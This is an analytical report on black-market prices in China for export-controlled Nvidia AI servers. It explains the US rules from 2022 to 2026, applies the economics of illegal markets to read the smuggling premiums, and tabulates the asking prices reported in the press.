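# Black-market prices for export-controlled AI chips and what they show about smuggling

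## The export controls and the chips they cover

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time its policy has been to refuse one. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, may still sell them in the United States and Japan. Chinese firms want them because they perform better, are in larger supply and have more mature software than the legal alternatives, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington. Of the 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Traders meet the demand on a black market, which here means sales in China of chips that reached the country in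 breach of US export law. Some sources call it a "grey market" because the sale itself breaks no Chinese law.

### The chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. That work is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first built to draw 3D scenes in video games.

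A large AI model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so several chips have to share the work and exchange results constantly. Nvidia therefore supplies its strongest chips mostly in sets of eight, on a single board with fast links between them. Manufacturers such as Supermicro and Dell build servers around these boards. The server is the usual unit of trade, in China as elsewhere, though some chips also come as single cards that plug into an ordinary machine. Anyone comparing prices has to check whether a figure is for a server or a card. For example, EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university's purchase of two H200 cards in October 2026 next to a dealer's quote for an eight-chip H200 server.

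To add up shipments of different models, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, compares chips by their operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its tables count 400 A100s as 126 H100e, so an A100 equals a little under a third of an H100, and they imply that a B200 equals about 2.5. The other values below follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

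| Chip | Nvidia generation | H100e per chip | Memory (GB) | Under the January 2026 performance ceiling for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, slowed for the Chinese market | about 0.15 | 96 | Yes |
| A100 | Ampere | about 0.3 | 40 or 80 | Yes |
| H100 | Hopper | 1 | 80 | Yes |
| H200 | Hopper | 1 | 141 | Yes |
| B200 | Blackwell | about 2.5 | up to 192 | No |
| B300 | Blackwell Ultra | about 2.5 | up to 288 | No |

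The measure leaves out memory, which matters for two of the chips. An H200 calculates no faster than an H100 but has more memory and reads it faster, so buyers prefer it even though both count as 1. The H20 calculates slowly but reads its memory faster than an H100 does. A chip running a trained model often has to wait for data from memory, so to a company that serves a chatbot, an H20 is worth more than 0.15 of an H100.

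US regulators use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). A B200's TPP is about 40,000, based on Epoch AI's ratio.

### The rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first chip rule in October 2022. It covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast but exchanged data more slowly, and sold them lawfully in China for about a year. In October 2023 BIS stopped considering the data rate, which extended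 the controls to the A800 and H800, and required licences for exports to more countries. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the revised limits.

These rules apply even to chips that never enter the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia, but under the foreign direct product rule, US law claims jurisdiction over foreign-made products that derive from American technology or software. A trader who sends a server containing these chips from Malaysia to China therefore needs a US licence, as an exporter in California does.

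In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It had already tightened the controls on China in April, when the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to the H20. Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s since 2024, which Epoch AI equates to about 220,000 H100e, so the requirement closed their main legal source of Nvidia chips. Washington reversed course in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself.

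A larger opening came on 8 December 2025, when President Donald Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. BIS put the policy into a rule the next month and announced it in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Until then, applications had faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials rejected them unless there were exceptional reasons for approval. The rule itself, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allows case-by-case review of applications for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The B200 and B300 exceed these limits and do not qualify.

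To qualify for the relaxation, an exporter has to certify that American customers will face no delay, and that shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from the shipments. The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Licence applications for sales from a third country, or to a Chinese company's data centre in, say, Malaysia, still face a presumption of denial.

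The US government uses that routing requirement to collect its 25% share of the sales. *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains the mechanism. A proclamation of 14 January 2026 puts a 25% tariff on imports of chips in two narrow performance bands, which fit the H200 and its nearest rival from AMD, unless the chips are for use in the United States. An H200 bound for China leaves the factory in Taiwan, enters the United States for testing, incurs the tariff there and then goes on to its buyer.

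Beijing was reluctant to let the chips in. Chinese customs had reportedly halted clearance of H200s by mid-January 2026, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. Washington kept licensing more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first H200s entered in August, when ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries under import permits that Beijing granted case by case. Each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, as James (2026) understood it in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, and most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* pointed out that most of the licensed chips would therefore go to Hong Kong,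 which lacks the electricity to run them.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, puts licensed sales at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October and the number of approved Chinese buyers at ten. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's consent. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the sales, because $2.4 billion spread over that many chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either most of the stock came from other sales or the count is too high.

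The newest rule deals with renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it in mid-November 2026 and attributed the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals roughly 760 H100s (95 servers), or fewer than 40 servers of B200s. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

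Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings, because data centres that share resources over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm also calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies contestable, so past deals may end in dispute. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

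Another part of the same rule targets smuggling by also requiring a licence for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS considers chips unusually likely to be diverted in those countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

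### How a Chinese firm gets restricted computing power

A firm in China can import chips under licence, buy smuggled ones, or rent machines in another country. Licensed imports need approval from both the US and China, and the H200 is the most advanced chip allowed. The US treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes, so the chips waiting there have already cleared American controls and need only Beijing's permission.

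Smuggling is in practice the only way to get a B200 or B300 into China. CNAS models two main methods. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud-computing company abroad, order large volumes directly from Nvidia or a server manufacturer, and forward part of the delivery to China. Sellers have told reporters of shipments relabelled as tea or toys.

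For years, Chinese companies could lawfully get around the controls by renting chips in other countries. The rules governed the physical movement of chips, and a Chinese company that logs in to a server in Malaysia moves no chips across a border. In April 2026 Epoch AI still described such rentals as generally permitted, subject to limits on use and to sanctions lists. The US House of Representatives had passed a bill against them in January 2026, but the November rule was the first to restrict them broadly. Rentals below the 12 million TPP threshold still need no licence under that rule.

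A company can both rent out computing power and smuggle chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and that US authorities are investigating it on suspicion that it also passed Nvidia chips to China. An outsider who sees a large order from such a company cannot easily tell whether the chips are for renting or smuggling.

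According to Epoch AI, reselling a smuggled server is not illegal in China once it is inside the country. Beijing's limits on H20 and H200 imports apply at the border. US law mainly threatens the people who obtain the chips under false pretences and ship them, many of whom work outside China, while a dealer in Shenzhen can advertise. For the CNAS report, a non-exhaustive search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that B300 servers were openly for sale in Shenzhen in November 2026, a week after the remote-access rule took effect. Journalists can collect prices because dealers advertise openly, but most of these are asking prices, and a quote does not prove that anyone paid it or that the dealer had the goods.

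### Terms

The *premium* is the gap between the black-market price and the price of the same hardware in the United States on the same date, as a percentage of the US price:

premium = (price in China − price in the US) ÷ price in the US × 100

A server that costs twice the American price carries a premium of 100%, and one that costs six times the American price carries a premium of 500%. News reports often confuse the multiple with the premium.

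*Diversion* occurs when a chip leaves the lawful supply chain for a forbidden buyer or place, such as when a cloud company in Malaysia resells servers it had promised to run itself. *Transshipment* means sending goods through a third country to hide their final destination. The two often occur together, but a chip can be diverted without passing through a third country, as when a buyer in California lies about the customer and ships directly to Hong Kong.

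*Interception* means that authorities seize goods before they reach the buyer. *Detection* is broader and includes any smuggling that authorities or journalists learn about, even years after delivery. If a smuggler delivers ten shipments and investigators later find the invoices for all of them, the interception rate is zero and the detection rate is 100%. Epoch AI argues that detection is easier because catching a repeat offender once exposes the earlier deals. A smuggler judging whether a shipment will be profitable has to consider both losing the goods to interception and possibly going to prison if the deal is detected after the buyer has paid.

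All of these terms describe a ban on exports to one country. The ban does not limit world production, so a smuggler can buy chips at the ordinary price in a large legal market and only has to get them across a border. A global cap would limit how many chips anyone may make. Any chips beyond the cap would have to be made in secret, and a buyer who wanted more than their permitted share of the legal chips would have to take them from someone else's share.

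## What economic theory says a black-market premium measures

A smuggler buys a server at the legal price, tries to get it into China and sells it if it arrives. The expected profit on each server is

expected profit = (1 − s)P − C − K − F

P is the black-market price and C the purchase price. The share of shipments that the smuggler loses is s. K covers handling costs such as freight, shell companies and bribes. F is the expected penalty: the chance of punishment multiplied by what the punishment would cost the smuggler in money. The smuggler pays C for every server but collects P only for those that arrive. Setting the profit to zero and solving for s gives the break-even loss rate:

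s* = 1 − (C + K + F) ÷ P

In April 2026 a B300 server cost about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States, according to industry sources cited in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard. With K and F set to zero, s* is 1 − 550,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 45%. A smuggler who bought 100 servers for $55 million and lost 45 of them would sell the other 55 for $55 million and break even.

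The true break-even rate must be lower, because smugglers have handling costs and risk prison. If K were $50,000 and F were $100,000, the rate would fall to 30%. The formula also assumes that the smuggler receives the full price the final buyer pays, although dealers in China take a share. The result also depends on the purchase price used. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, which relays Financial Times reporting, compares that price in China with about $400,000 in the United States for a DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand version of the server. Those figures give a break-even rate of 64%, compared with 50% if the purchase price is $550,000.

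When K and F are zero, the break-even rate depends only on the premium: s* = premium ÷ (100% + premium). The April premium of 82% gives a break-even rate of 45%. In late November 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported asking prices of five to six times the American price. That is a premium of 400% to 500%, which gives a break-even rate of 80% to 83%.

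It would be a mistake to read s* as the level of enforcement at which smuggling stops. It holds for one price, and the price changes with the losses. Solving the same equation for P shows what smugglers need to charge at a given loss rate:

P = (C + K + F) ÷ (1 − s)

If smugglers buy servers for $550,000 each, have no other costs, and lose 45% of their shipments, they must sell each server that arrives for $1 million to break even. The break-even price rises to $1.375 million if they lose 60% and $2.75 million if they lose 80%. Some smuggling continues as long as some buyers will pay the higher price.

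### How risk becomes part of the price

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Becker wrote the expected benefit as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment converted into money, and U the satisfaction that a person gets from a given income. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. Which of them deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A 10% chance of a $3 million penalty and a 1% chance of a $30 million penalty both cost $300,000 on average. Someone who dislikes risk fears the rare, ruinous penalty more, while someone who enjoys risk fears the likelier one more. The F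 in the smuggler's calculation is therefore a personal valuation. Two smugglers who face the same law and the same odds can require different prices.

Reuter and Kleiman's *Risks and Prices* (1986), a study of how law enforcement affects illegal drug prices, extended this reasoning from the offender to the market. People sell drugs to make money, and newcomers can enter the trade easily, so they keep entering until the return, adjusted for risk, is no better than in other work. The price then has to compensate sellers for the chance of prison or injury, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work in safer places.

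An estimate for regular drug sellers in Washington, D.C. in the 1980s shows how the calculation works. *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction* (Caulkins and MacCoun, 2003) takes it from an earlier study that MacCoun co-wrote. A seller made about $27,000 a year after paying for the drugs, but faced a 7% chance of serious injury, a 1.4% chance of death and a 22% chance of prison for an average of 18 months. Subtracting a money value for each risk left about $5,500, or $6.65 for each hour of selling. Sellers who also had lawful jobs earned a median of $7 an hour in those jobs.

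*The Risks and Rewards of Criminal Activity* (Viscusi 1986) found that compensation for the risks of arrest, conviction and prison made up between half and two-thirds of all crime income. Its sample was Black inner-city youths who reported their own crimes and their own estimates of the risk.

Interception should raise the price of smuggled chips much more than the price of cocaine, because the purchase price of the hardware makes up much more of what the final buyer pays. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) divides the American retail price of cocaine in 1990 into its parts. Compensation for the risk of prison accounted for 24%, compensation for physical danger for 33%, seized drugs and assets for 8% to 11%, and the wholesale price in Colombia for only 1%. If police seize a third of all shipments, traffickers must send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they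 sell, but at the Colombian price the extra half kilogram costs almost nothing. The purchase price of a B300 server, by contrast, was 55% of its black-market price in April 2026. A smuggler who lost a third of those servers would have to spend an extra $275,000 on hardware for each one delivered.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) put these ideas into a formula for the price of any banned product in *The Market for Illegal Goods*. They assume that suppliers compete and have the same costs, so expected profit is zero, and their formula is algebraically the same as the equation for P above. The gap between the illegal and legal prices then consists of spending to avoid the authorities, the value of goods lost, and expected punishment.

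As a hypothetical example, suppose that smugglers lost 10% of their B300 servers in April 2026 and spent $50,000 on handling each one. They would have had to ship an average of 1.11 servers for each one delivered. Of the $450,000 gap between the two prices, handling would account for $50,000 and lost goods for about $67,000. The remaining $333,000 would be compensation for the risk of punishment. A 30% loss rate and much less fear of prison could produce the same gap, so the gap alone is not enough to determine the interception rate.

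In the model, a smuggler loses the goods and is punished at the same moment. Chip smugglers can be punished long after delivery, so interception determines s, while F also depends on later detection. Fear of prison can therefore make the premium large even if customs officers stop almost no shipments.

Smugglers who escape also make far more than the average. In the example above, expected profit is zero, yet a smuggler who avoids both seizure and punishment makes $400,000 per server. Harsher penalties increase that profit, because the market price rises to cover the added risk and smugglers who aren't caught still receive the higher price. Theory therefore predicts that successful smugglers will make large profits even in a competitive trade, so their profits do not prove that smuggling pays well on average.

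### Profit, taxes and missing warranties

Competition may not remove all the profit. In a version of Becker and colleagues' model where suppliers' costs differ, the price equals the costs of the most expensive supplier whom buyers still need, and suppliers with lower costs keep the difference. A server manufacturer's employee who can get large orders approved has an advantage that a trader with a new shell company cannot copy. If the trader needs $1 million to deliver a server and the employee needs $700,000, the employee makes $300,000 from the connection.

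Raising the insider's costs by $100,000 would reduce that profit but not change the price. Removing the insider would force customers to use more expensive suppliers. The April 2026 shortage fits the second case, because The Standard's sources say it began after the March prosecution of a Supermicro co-founder.

A single supplier, or a group that acted as one, could charge still more. Under the formula in Becker and colleagues, a monopolist sets the price at three times cost if customers buy 1.5% less for each 1% increase in price. A server that cost $550,000 to deliver would then sell for $1.65 million, without any change in enforcement. There is no direct evidence that one network controls the chip trade, and the many dealers in Shenzhen suggest that at least the retail market is competitive. Fewer buyers may handle the large purchases from manufacturers.

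Economists call income that comes from scarcity a rent. *The economics of compute export controls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that quantity limits create rents that drive circumvention, and that taxes create smaller rents. If buyers could freely import chips by paying a 25% tariff, the black-market price would stay below about 125% of the American price, since buyers would otherwise import legally. The H200 has such a legal route, but licences and Beijing's permits restrict it, so its black-market price could exceed that level.

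Chinese taxes may also account for part of the gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, resale inside China is lawful only if the proper taxes are paid. If a $1 million quote includes China's standard 13% value-added tax, about $115,000 of it is tax, whereas American quotes normally leave out sales tax. Press reports rarely specify whether a price includes tax.

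The lack of a warranty, by contrast, lowers the premium. Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems, so a buyer in China pays more for a worse product. Fear of American sanctions also lowers what buyers will offer, and The Standard's sources say it leads many Chinese technology companies to avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books. A server with full support and no legal risk would sell at a higher premium than dealers now quote.

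Even a change in the American price, C, can alter the percentage. If C rises from $550,000 to $600,000 while the smugglers' other costs and the 10% loss rate stay the same, the competitive price rises by about $56,000 and the premium drops from 82% to 76%. Caulkins and Reuter call this the additive model of price increases. In the multiplicative model, costs along the chain rise in proportion to the value of the goods, as they might if theft were the main danger, and the percentage stays constant. They consider it an open question which model fits drugs. For chips, looking at the gap in dollars as well as the percentage is safer.

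### Why the premium does not reveal the volume

The best-known theory of smuggling and price gaps comes from Indonesia, where traders in the 1950s and 1960s smuggled out rubber, copra and coffee to avoid taxes and controls. *A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia* (Pitt, 1979) sought to explain why firms also exported legally at an apparent loss. The domestic price of rubber was higher than what a legal exporter received after tax, a gap Pitt called price disparity.

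His explanation was that legal trade hides smuggling. A firm that buys large amounts of rubber and declares almost no exports attracts attention, so it declares a reasonable amount and can then underreport the weight or quality of the rest. Suppose smuggled rubber earns 100 a tonne and legal rubber earns 60 after tax. A firm that smuggles half its rubber and exports the rest legally earns 80 on average, and competition forces it to pay growers about 80. It loses 20 on every legal tonne and accepts the loss as a cost of smuggling.

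A cloud company in Southeast Asia might run some servers for real customers and forward others to China. It would be using lawful business in much the same way, except that its lawful business may be profitable. By Pitt's reasoning, growth in the legal trade makes smuggling cheaper, so more chips could reach China even as the premium fell.

Pitt stated that a price gap can show that smuggling exists but cannot show how much there is. The amount depends on what he called the smuggling function, which relates the quantity that gets through to the goods a firm puts into smuggling and to its legal trade. Nobody outside the smuggling business knows that relation.

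Indonesian coffee illustrates the difficulty. Its price disparity was 40% to 45% in 1960 and 1961 and rose to more than 200% in 1962, when Indonesia joined the International Coffee Organization and had to adopt an export quota. Pitt concluded that smuggling had risen sharply, or that the smuggling function had changed abruptly, or both. He did estimate a volume for rubber, but he had to assume a constant smuggling function and use records of legal exports from 1949 to 1972. He estimated that 262,000 tonnes were smuggled in 1960, or 41% of the total trade.

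The same ambiguity affects any increase in chip prices. If enforcement tightens, smugglers require more money for each server, so the price rises and buyers take fewer. If Chinese companies want more computing power, the price also rises, but smugglers bring in more servers. Inferring whether supply or demand shifted therefore requires information on quantity as well as price. In April 2026, the sources behind the $1 million price named both causes, and Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* also cites a crackdown on smuggling amid a rush of demand.

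Chinese rental prices for B300s rose nearly 10% between mid-November and early December 2026, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on the South China Morning Post. American rental prices fell about 7% between October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. A worldwide surge in demand would have raised both, so the cause probably lies in China's own market.

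But supply and demand there changed at the same time. Shenzhen resellers had run out of B300 servers, and new American limits on remote access were sending customers who had rented abroad back to machines in China. The rental figures don't show how much each change contributed.

The lack of stock also casts doubt on the $3 million price in the same report. Caulkins and Reuter use oil to show the difference between an expensive product and an unavailable one. In July 2008 drivers paid very high prices but could always fill their tanks, while during the 1973 embargo some filling stations had no petrol at all. If B300s are similarly unavailable, a record premium may coincide with almost no deliveries.

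### What happens when the price triples

How far purchases fall after a price increase depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. An elasticity of −0.5 means that buyers take about 0.5% less when the price rises by 1%. For large changes one cannot simply multiply the percentages, since a 200% increase at −0.5 would then reduce purchases to zero. If the elasticity stays constant along the whole demand curve, the correct rule is

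new quantity ÷ old quantity = (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity

Suppose Chinese buyers buy 1,000 smuggled servers at $1 million each and the price then triples. In the last row of the table, buyers also want twice as many servers as before at any given price.

| Case | Elasticity | Servers sold | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | – | 1,000 | $1 billion |
| Price triples, demand unchanged | −0.5 | 577 | $1.73 billion |
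| Price triples, demand unchanged | −1.5 | 192 | $0.58 billion |
| Price triples, demand doubles | −0.5 | 1,155 | $3.46 billion |

If the price triples and the elasticity of demand is −0.5, quantity falls to 58% of its earlier level and spending rises by 73%. With an elasticity of −1.5, quantity falls to 19% and spending falls by 42%. If demand has also doubled, smugglers sell 15% more servers at an elasticity of −0.5. An observer who knows only the price cannot tell which of these cases describes the market.

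Buyers' spending funds the smuggling industry. Becker and colleagues assume in their model that suppliers make no excess profit, so everything buyers spend covers the resources used to bring in the goods, including compensation for risk. When the price elasticity of demand is between 0 and −1, tougher enforcement reduces the quantity smuggled but draws more money and people into the trade. When demand is more elastic, tougher enforcement reduces both the quantity and the resources used.

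How sensitive demand for AI chips is to price depends largely on substitutes. James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that buyers in June 2026 were bidding up the price of old A100 servers and converting gaming processors. Semafor describes large Chinese companies competing for Huawei chips. Such alternatives make demand for any one Nvidia model fairly elastic. Demand for restricted chips as a group is less elastic, since a buyer who switches from a B300 to a smuggled H100 is still buying on the black market. Restrictions on overseas rental remove an alternative, and probably make demand for smuggled hardware larger and less sensitive to price.

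### Smugglers who misjudge risk or have state backing

This all assumes that smugglers estimate their risks reasonably well and work for profit. The drug trade gives some reason to doubt the first assumption. Caulkins and Reuter find it plausible that the risk of prison for an American cocaine seller was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet the price was only a quarter as high. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the few available studies and concluded that prohibition itself raises prices greatly, but they found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further.

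Lower costs as dealers gained experience may explain part of the decline. Caulkins and MacCoun add that sellers may misjudge the risk. A seller usually decides whether to buy and resell one batch of drugs at a time, and in their example each batch carries less than a 1% chance of arrest, conviction or death. Over a year of 60 batches, the chance is about 36%. Few people who accept the risk of one batch would knowingly accept the risk of the whole year, but each success makes the next batch seem safer, as does optimism. People also often give small chances of disaster too much weight, which has the opposite effect. Caulkins and MacCoun consider misjudged risk a plausible contributor to the decline but do not measure how much it contributed.

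A chip smuggler could make the same mistake. If each shipment carried a 2% chance of eventual prosecution, a smuggler who made 30 shipments would have a 45% chance of being prosecuted. Early success is especially misleading when cases take years to build, since a smuggler who has heard nothing from the authorities may already be under investigation.

If smugglers misjudge the risk, the premium won't accurately reflect it. Overconfident smugglers accept too little money, so a low premium might reflect ignorance instead of weak enforcement. Longer prison sentences would also raise the price less than the theory predicts if smugglers gave them little thought. Misjudgement affects the break-even loss rate less, because that rate is based on servers that fail to arrive, and smugglers notice those losses quickly.

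State backing would change the calculation more. A government that wanted the chips for military or strategic reasons could cover the losses, so smuggling could continue above the break-even rate. It could also protect people inside China, which would lower F, but it could do less for partners abroad whom American prosecutors can reach.

There is little public evidence of such backing, and what exists concerns the buyers. The Hungarian report *Hatszoros áron árulják az Nvidia chipjeit Kínában* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) mentions that the procurement records of Chinese state institutions include orders for banned products. A state laboratory that buys from a private dealer increases demand and may make it less sensitive to price, but the smuggler who supplies that dealer still has to cover the cost of every lost server.

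## Reported prices in China, 2023 to November 2026

Most of the known prices for smuggled AI chips are quotes that traders gave to journalists at a few news organizations, chiefly Reuters and the Financial Times. No exchange trades these chips, and no government agency records their prices. Technology sites repeat the traders' quotes, so several articles with the same figure may come from one set of interviews.

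Some of the earliest quotes come from Reuters, whose reporters visited Huaqiangbei, an electronics district in Shenzhen, in June 2023. Two vendors there offered them A100 cards for $20,000 each, about twice the usual price. The H100 prices for 2024 come from the Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China*. For 2025, Notebookcheck and DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* relay a Financial Times investigation of distributors who sold B200 servers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* (2026) takes its price from the South China Morning Post.

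Prices for the B300 are the best documented. Reuters first reported a price of $1 million on 30 April, citing four anonymous people in the industry, two of whom also supplied the American price (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). In June the Financial Times asked chip traders about prices, according to James. *倒卖B300* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caijing, covers the autumn and describes the brokers who try to match buyers with owners. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) and *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) both give a price of $2.8 million for early November. Later that month Joshua Yang of the Washington Post found B300 servers on sale in Shenzhen, according to Stan.

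The table converts yuan at about 7.1 to the dollar for prices through 2025 and at 6.83, the rate in the Reuters report, for 2026. "Implied" marks a reference price calculated from a premium the source reported.

| Date | Hardware | Price in China | US price | Premium | Who reported it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 card | $20,000 | about $10,000 | about 100% | Reuters: two vendors in a Shenzhen market |
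| Peak, by 2024 | H100 server | over 3m yuan ($420,000) | $280,000–300,000 (official) | 40–50% | Economic Daily News: market quotes |
| 2024, after the fall | H100 server | 2.7–2.8m yuan ($380,000–390,000) | $280,000–300,000 (official) | about 25–40% | Economic Daily News: market quotes |
| May 2025 | B200 server | over 4m yuan ($560,000) | about $300,000 (implied) | about 85% | Financial Times: distributors |
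| July 2025 | B200 server | 3–3.5m yuan ($420,000–490,000) | about $300,000 (implied) | about 50% | Financial Times: distributors |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | about 4m yuan ($565,000) | $500,000 | 13% | Reuters: industry sources |
| January 2026 | H200 server | $330,000 | $220,000 (China list price, implied) | 50% over the China list price | South China Morning Post: resellers |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 5.5–7m yuan ($0.8–1m) | $550,000 | 46–82% | Reuters (7m): industry sources; Caijing (the range): traders |
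| June 2026 | DGX B300 server | over 8m yuan ($1.17m) | almost $400,000 | about 190% | Financial Times: chip traders |
| September 2026 | B300 server | over 15m yuan ($2.2m) | $550,000 | about 300% | Caijing: traders |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 server | over 17m yuan ($2.5m) | $550,000 | about 350% | Caijing: Shenzhen quotes |
| Early November 2026 | B300 server | $2.8m | about $550,000 | about 400% | Downing; Udinmwen: news reports |
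| Late November 2026 | B300 server | $3–3.4m | $500,000–600,000 | 400–500% | Washington Post: a visit to Shenzhen's market; other press reports |

The Financial Times also reported prices for two products whose current American prices are harder to find. The price of a server with eight A100s, a chip from 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan ($88,000) in June 2026. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, rose from roughly 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 yuan.

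The asking price of a B300 server in China rose almost sixfold in about a year, from 4 million yuan to around 23 million at the top of the range. The American price rose by a fifth at most, so nearly all of the increase in the premium came from the rise in the Chinese price.

Prices per server don't show how cheap smuggled computing power was in 2025, because each generation of chips is faster than the last. An H100 server supplies 8 H100e and a B200 or B300 server about 20. Per H100e, buyers in China paid around $48,000 after the 2024 price fall, $23,000 in July 2025 and $28,000 at the end of that year. They would have paid $50,000 in April 2026 and at least $150,000 in late November. A buyer in the United States paid about $27,500 in April. So for part of 2025, a Chinese company could buy a unit of computing power on the black market for less than half what it had cost a year earlier, even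 though the export ban was still in force.

The same conversion shows how far the shortage spread to old hardware. An A100 server supplies about 2.5 H100e. Its price per H100e rose from 80,000 yuan in late 2025, 40% of the B300's, to as much as 240,000 yuan by June 2026, 60% of the B300's. People were buying slow, power-hungry machines that they would have passed over six months before. The A100 is an even worse deal once memory and energy use, which H100e leaves out, are counted.

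### Asking prices and actual sales

Almost all the prices in the table are asking prices. The Washington Post could not authenticate the hardware on offer in Shenzhen in November 2026, and sellers wanted a deposit before they would show it. Buyers therefore had to pay the deposit before they could check whether the seller had a B300 server, or any server at all.

Caijing reports that little actual supply backs many of the quotes. A broker it calls Zhou Zijie flew to Shenzhen in August 2026 because he had heard that 1,000 B300 servers were in stock there. On his third day he learned that the owner of some B300s was staying at a hotel near Zhuzilin, where he found forty or fifty people waiting. Everyone he asked was also a broker. After more than two hours, three of the owner's employees arrived, and Zhou got their contact details but no server. Two months after he arrived in Shenzhen, he had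 not closed a single deal.

Former restaurateurs, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners entered the trade at about the same time. Owners of the machines put up with brokers because they cannot tell a real customer from a competitor or a curious onlooker, and fear that someone will report them. Each extra broker shields the owner from some of that risk but expects a fee, so the price at the end of a long chain may be well above what the owner receives. Ten brokers can also advertise the same machine to ten reporters, so a large number of offers is weak evidence of a large stock.

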